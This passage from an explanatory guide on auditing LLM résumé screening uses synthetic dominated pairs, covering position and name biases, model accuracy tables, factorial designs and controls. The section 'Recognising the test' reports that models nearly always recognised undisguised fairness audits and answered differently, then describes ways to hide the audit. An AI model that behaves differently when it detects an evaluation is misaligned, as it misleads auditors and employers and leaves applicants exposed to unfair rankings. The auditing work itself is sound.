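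If the system compares résumés side by side, their order can affect the choice, and the direction of the effect differs between studies. The models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the second résumé. In Rozado (2026), *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, 22 models chose between similarly qualified applicants and picked the first one 63.5% of the time. Only one model leaned towards the second. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order, which prevents position from favouring the stronger applicants on average. Randomising can't show whether position caused a particular reversal, so the auditor still needs to run each pair in both orders.

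Names can also affect which résumé wins. Rozado showed models each pair of résumés twice, swapping a male and a female name between them, and the models chose the candidate with the female name 56.9% of the time. The labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" had a small effect too, with A chosen 52.3% of the time. If the system scores résumés separately, both versions can have the same name. If it compares them side by side, the auditor should swap the names or labels between runs.

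### Results for gaps of one to three qualifications

Castleman and colleagues (February 2026) built pairs from 186 job advertisements for 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the résumés. Each base résumé had only the required qualifications. Weaker versions lacked one to three of these, and stronger versions added one to three preferred qualifications. This gave 2,361 pairs of unequal applicants. The nine models tested could choose either applicant or abstain.

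The table shows how often each model chose the better applicant. The ranges cover the two generating models. The last two columns are averages over all three gaps for software engineering jobs, first with generated résumés and then with real ones.

| Model | Gap of one | Gap of two | Gap of three | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 97% | 92% |
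| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 94% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 89% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 96% | 81% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 90% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 80% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 72% | 43% |

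Most errors were abstentions. Only 10% of GPT-5's errors were reversals, in which the model favoured the weaker applicant. If that share was similar at every gap, GPT-5 reversed between 1 and 2% of the closest pairs. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as 65% of its errors were reversals.

The set-up may have encouraged abstentions. The prompt asked models to abstain if the two applicants were equally qualified, and two one-page résumés that differ by a single line can look equal for practical purposes. Whether abstaining is a fault depends, as with any tie, on what the employer does next.

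The best results are also close to the limit of what these pairs can measure. Castleman and colleagues found errors in 5% of the pairs they checked by hand. If the unchecked pairs have a similar error rate, it is higher than GPT-5's error rate of 1 to 2% at a gap of three. They removed the faulty pairs and all pairs of unequal applicants whose résumés differed by fewer than 120 characters. This changed the models' results by only 0.4 percentage points on average, so faulty pairs probably don't explain the main findings. But an auditor who wants to distinguish a model that scores 98% from one that scores 99.5% should check by hand every pair the model fails. The length filter can also remove valid pairs, such as one where the only edit adds "SQL" to a list of skills.

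The effect of a one-qualification gap can also depend on which qualification is missing. Roy and colleagues estimated how much each required qualification affected the scores for every combination of 14 jobs and four models. The effects differed between qualifications in 39 of the 56 combinations. An auditor should therefore report results for each qualification separately where there are enough pairs, since a good average can hide a qualification that doesn't affect the model's scores.

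The wording of the prompt mattered more for some models than others. Castleman and colleagues report an average standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across three versions of the prompt. However, Gemma 3 12B fell from 96% to 69% when a person rephrased the prompt, and the added errors were abstentions. The auditor should use the employer's own prompt if possible.

#### Real résumés

For the last column of the table, Castleman and colleagues took anonymised résumés posted on Reddit. They added any missing required qualifications, made the same kinds of edit as before, and reworded the result. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average.

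About a third of that drop comes from Llama 3.3 70B alone. Without it, the average drop is about 7 points. The extra errors in this test were all abstentions, which rose by 10 points on average, while reversals, where a model prefers the weaker applicant, stayed at about 2% of pairs. Real résumés contain more material unrelated to the edit, which may make a single added qualification harder to notice.

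The test is small, and rewording replaces some of the human style that makes real résumés useful. Rewording also affects only the edited version, so if a model scores machine-written prose higher, the stronger applicant benefits in pairs made by adding material and the weaker applicant benefits in pairs made by deleting it. An auditor can avoid this by editing single sentences and leaving the rest as the applicant wrote it.

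#### Newer models

None of the nine models is newer than September 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Roy and colleagues used the same method on four open models, including the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and MiniMax-M3. The models scored résumés from 0 to 100, and the scores generally rose when the researchers added three qualifications and fell when they removed three. But when the models chose the best of four résumés, they were most likely to pick the strongest if it was listed last, and less likely the closer it was to the top. Newer models can therefore still have serious faults, but the two studies don't show how much models have improved, because they used different jobs, résumés and measures.

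### Changing only the presentation

Chen and Xiao (September 2026) tested whether a ranking changes when the same facts appear in a different form. They based their 102 invented candidates on O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Each of the 17 occupations had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified applicants, who differed in skills, experience and achievements. An auditor who copies this design should check that each stronger applicant is at least as good as the weaker one on every criterion, because a "qualified" applicant could still be worse than a "borderline" one on some of them.

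Each candidate had five résumés. One was a plain version with bullet points. The others added redundant text, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI writing assistant might, or imitated the jumbled text extracted from a badly formatted file. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact, gained an unsupported skill or revealed the applicant's level. It accepted 505 of the 510 résumés.

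Each model scored the résumés one at a time. Llama 3.1 8B did best, giving the stronger applicant the higher score in 78.1% of pairs. But 29.6% of its decisions changed when both résumés in a pair were switched from the plain version to one of the others. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 64.4% and 41.4%.

If each version of a pair independently had a 78.1% chance of being judged correctly, at least 34% of the decisions would change. Llama's 29.6% is not much better. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because a fifth of the original pairs matched equally competent applicants, for whom neither order is wrong. Chen and Xiao's formula also counts a shift from a tie to a lead as a change. The 29.6% therefore measures instability, and the reversal rate could be lower or higher.

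All the models in the study are small and date from 2024, and their results depended heavily on how Chen and Xiao formatted the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% with a plain prompt and did better only with its native chat format, which marks the user's message as it was marked in training. Larger models may be steadier, but an auditor can't assume so without testing them.

A method can be stable without being accurate. BM25, a standard keyword search method, changed only 4% of its decisions but ranked 48.8% of the pairs correctly. Chen and Xiao explain that many key phrases stay the same across the five versions, which keeps a keyword method's rankings stable.

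Giving the two applicants different presentations makes this design a harder test. Suppose an extra qualification adds 3 points to an applicant's score and polished prose adds 5. The stronger applicant wins by 3 points when both résumés are plain or both are polished, but loses by 2 when only the weaker applicant's résumé is polished. With two levels of qualification and five presentations, each base résumé provides five pairs with matching presentations and 20 with different ones. The pairs with different presentations can reveal cases where something irrelevant outweighs a real qualification, a fault that ordinary synthetic pairs miss. But if writing is one of the criteria, polished prose may count as merit, so the auditor should vary only the layout.

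### Factorial designs

An auditor can use a full factorial design, which creates a profile for every combination of attribute values, instead of editing one qualification at a time. Ten yes-or-no criteria give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ profiles, which form $3^{10} - 2^{10} = 58{,}025$ dominated pairs. In 5,120 of these pairs, the applicants differ on only one criterion.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used this design for software developers on a European freelance marketplace. They took values for skills, experience, reputation, daily rate and other attributes from real profiles and combined them into 10,800 artificial ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each profile for 16 project descriptions, and scored each of the 172,800 combinations three times. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in its scores.

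The main advantage is that the attributes vary independently. In a real pool, experienced freelancers also tend to have better reputations, so it's hard to tell which of the two raises a model's scores. In the factorial design, having one year of experience instead of the required five lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points on the ten-point scale, and having no reputation lowered it by 1.19.

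These averages can hide reversals, where the weaker profile in a pair scores higher. Profiles with a bachelor's degree scored 0.06 points lower on average than those with a master's. The master's degree could have helped slightly in every pair, or it could have helped in some pairs and hurt in almost as many. The design contains 5,400 pairs of profiles that differ only in the degree, or 86,400 comparisons over the 16 projects, so an auditor with the scores could count the reversals.

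The same independence produces some strange profiles. The model gave lower scores to freelancers who charged less than the client's budget of €400 a day, explaining in one case that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". That is a sensible guess in a real market, but here each profile already stated the freelancer's years of experience, and the design paired low rates with every level of experience. An auditor who listed a low price as a criterion would find many reversals, but some of them might disappear in a pool where low-priced, highly experienced developers are rare.

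### Answering the likely objections

When a synthetic pair produces a reversal, the employer can argue that the pair was unrealistic. A vendor's critic can also discount a good result, since an artificial pair may be too easy. The auditor can build in controls for most of these objections from the start.

Adding a qualification usually makes a résumé longer, and deleting one makes it shorter, so a system that always prefers the longer résumé could get every pair right. The 10% limit on length differences that Castleman and colleagues used doesn't prevent this, because it allows a 400-word résumé to change by 40 words, and many of the edits are shorter than that.

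A better control is a neutral edit of the same length, like the irrelevant sentences that Rastogi added to the quiz profiles. The auditor makes three versions of the same résumé:

| Version | Added line | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 69 |
| Neutral | Worked from the company's office in the city centre | 71 |
| Stronger | Wrote SQL queries for the company's monthly sales reports | 74 |

The SQL line and the neutral line each have nine words. In this invented example, adding the SQL line raises the score by 5 points, but adding any line raises it by 2, so the qualification itself adds 3. The dominated pair to report is the version with the SQL line and the version with the neutral line. Because the qualification replaces a neutral line, the length stays constant without removing anything relevant.

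The wording of an edit can also make a pair too easy. In one of Castleman and colleagues' résumés, for instance, the line about "technical curiosity" copied the advertisement almost word for word, so a system could find the stronger applicant by matching phrases. Because real applicants describe the same quality in their own words, the auditor should paraphrase the advertisement or borrow sentences from real applications.

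#### Machine-written style

Models may react differently to machine-written résumés than to human-written ones. If one model writes both résumés in a pair, its style can't favour either applicant, but it can still make the difference between them easier or harder to see. All nine models did at least as well on Gemini's résumés as on Claude's at every gap, and GPT-4o-Mini did 16 points better on Gemini's at a gap of two. An auditor who used only one generating model would have missed this difference.

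Castleman and colleagues found no sign that Claude and Gemini consistently did better on their own résumés. Using several generators is still an easy precaution. Rozado used 13 models and seven prompts to write 700 CVs, but warns that they may lack the variety of real ones. Editing real résumés is the more convincing control, as long as most of the original text is kept.

#### Implausible applicants

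Random edits to résumés can produce a junior developer with a doctorate and ten certificates, or a nurse practitioner without a nursing qualification. The dominance principle still holds for such applicants, because whoever is better on every criterion should not lose. But a reader may suspect that the résumé is false, and honesty matters to employers even if it isn't one of the listed criteria. Reversals among unrealistic applicants also show little about how often the system misranks real ones.

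The auditor can reduce this problem by editing one or two qualifications at a time and keeping each within the range found in the real pool. A recruiter who doesn't know the purpose of the test can then read a sample and mark any applicant who seems unbelievable. If the reversals disappear when the auditor removes pairs with marked applicants, the edits probably caused them.

#### Overqualification

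An added qualification may make an applicant look overqualified. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not penalise this in Hoffmann and colleagues' test, where nine years of experience for a project that required five raised the score by 0.07 points. This result comes from one model judging freelancers and may not hold for other models or permanent jobs.

If the auditor creates the weaker applicant by deleting a required skill from an application that only just meets the requirements, the employer can't call the stronger applicant overqualified. However, leftover evidence may suggest that the weaker applicant still has the skill. The auditor should therefore use both additions and deletions and report them separately. If a system ranks the weaker applicant higher after both additions and deletions of SQL experience, neither overqualification nor leftover evidence can explain all of its reversals.

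#### Recognising the test

Two nearly identical résumés side by side are an obvious sign of a test, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently than it would with real applicants. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests, using hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models nearly always recognised undisguised audits. They also declared a tie in every comparison of otherwise identical applications, whether the differing detail was race or a hobby.

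A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but the auditor can make recognition much less likely by scoring each résumé in a separate request, as Chen and Xiao did. If the employer's system processes applicants in batches, the auditor can put the two versions in different batches among real applications, so the model never receives them together.

This only works if the employer's system scores applicants separately. Scores can miss faults that appear in comparisons. Rozado's models clearly favoured female names when choosing between two résumés, but the difference was negligible when they rated the same résumés one at a time. For a system that compares applicants directly, the auditor can reword one of the résumés so they don't look like copies. Rewording brings back the instability that Chen and Xiao found, so the auditor should test several rewordings of both résumés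 in each pair and use only the average result.

### Checking synthetic pairs against natural ones

Even a few natural pairs can show whether the synthetic ones are realistic. If A dominates B in a natural pair, we can edit B's application, using evidence like A's, until it matches A's ratings on every criterion. The edited application, H, forms a synthetic pair with B that has exactly the same ratings as the natural pair, so the system should separate H from B about as much as it separates A from B.

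If $s$ is the system's score, the difference between the two gaps is

$$[s(H) - s(B)] - [s(A) - s(B)] = s(H) - s(A).$$

The auditor can average this over all the natural pairs, whether or not the system reversed them. An average close to zero gives no sign that the edits are too obvious or too subtle overall. If H scores 8 points higher than A on average, the system probably gives the edits more credit than it gives real evidence, and the synthetic pairs make it look better than it is. This comparison uses the size of every score difference, so it can be informative even when there are too few natural pairs to measure a reversal rate. The standard error still has to allow for applicants who appear in several pairs.

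The same edited résumé helps explain a natural reversal. Suppose B scores 75 and A scores 70. The gap splits into two parts:

$$s(B) - s(A) = [s(B) - s(H)] + [s(H) - s(A)].$$

The left side is positive, so at least one of the parts must be too. If the first is positive, the system lowered B's score after B improved on the listed criteria. If the second is positive, the system gave different scores to two applications with the same ratings, so it responded to something the ratings don't capture.

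If H scores 81, the first part is $-6$ and the second is $11$. The improvements raised the score, as they should, and the reversal comes from other differences between the two applications. The auditor can look for the cause by swapping the layout, the employers' names or the order of the sections between H and A, one at a time. The cause could also be a small difference in quality that is lost when the ratings are rounded, so the raters should compare H and A as well.

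If H scores only 68, the first part is 7, and the auditor can add the improvements one at a time to see which lowered the score. The order may matter if the system lets criteria interact, so it is worth trying more than one order. Each step also creates a synthetic dominated pair, with a much smaller margin than the natural pair it came from.
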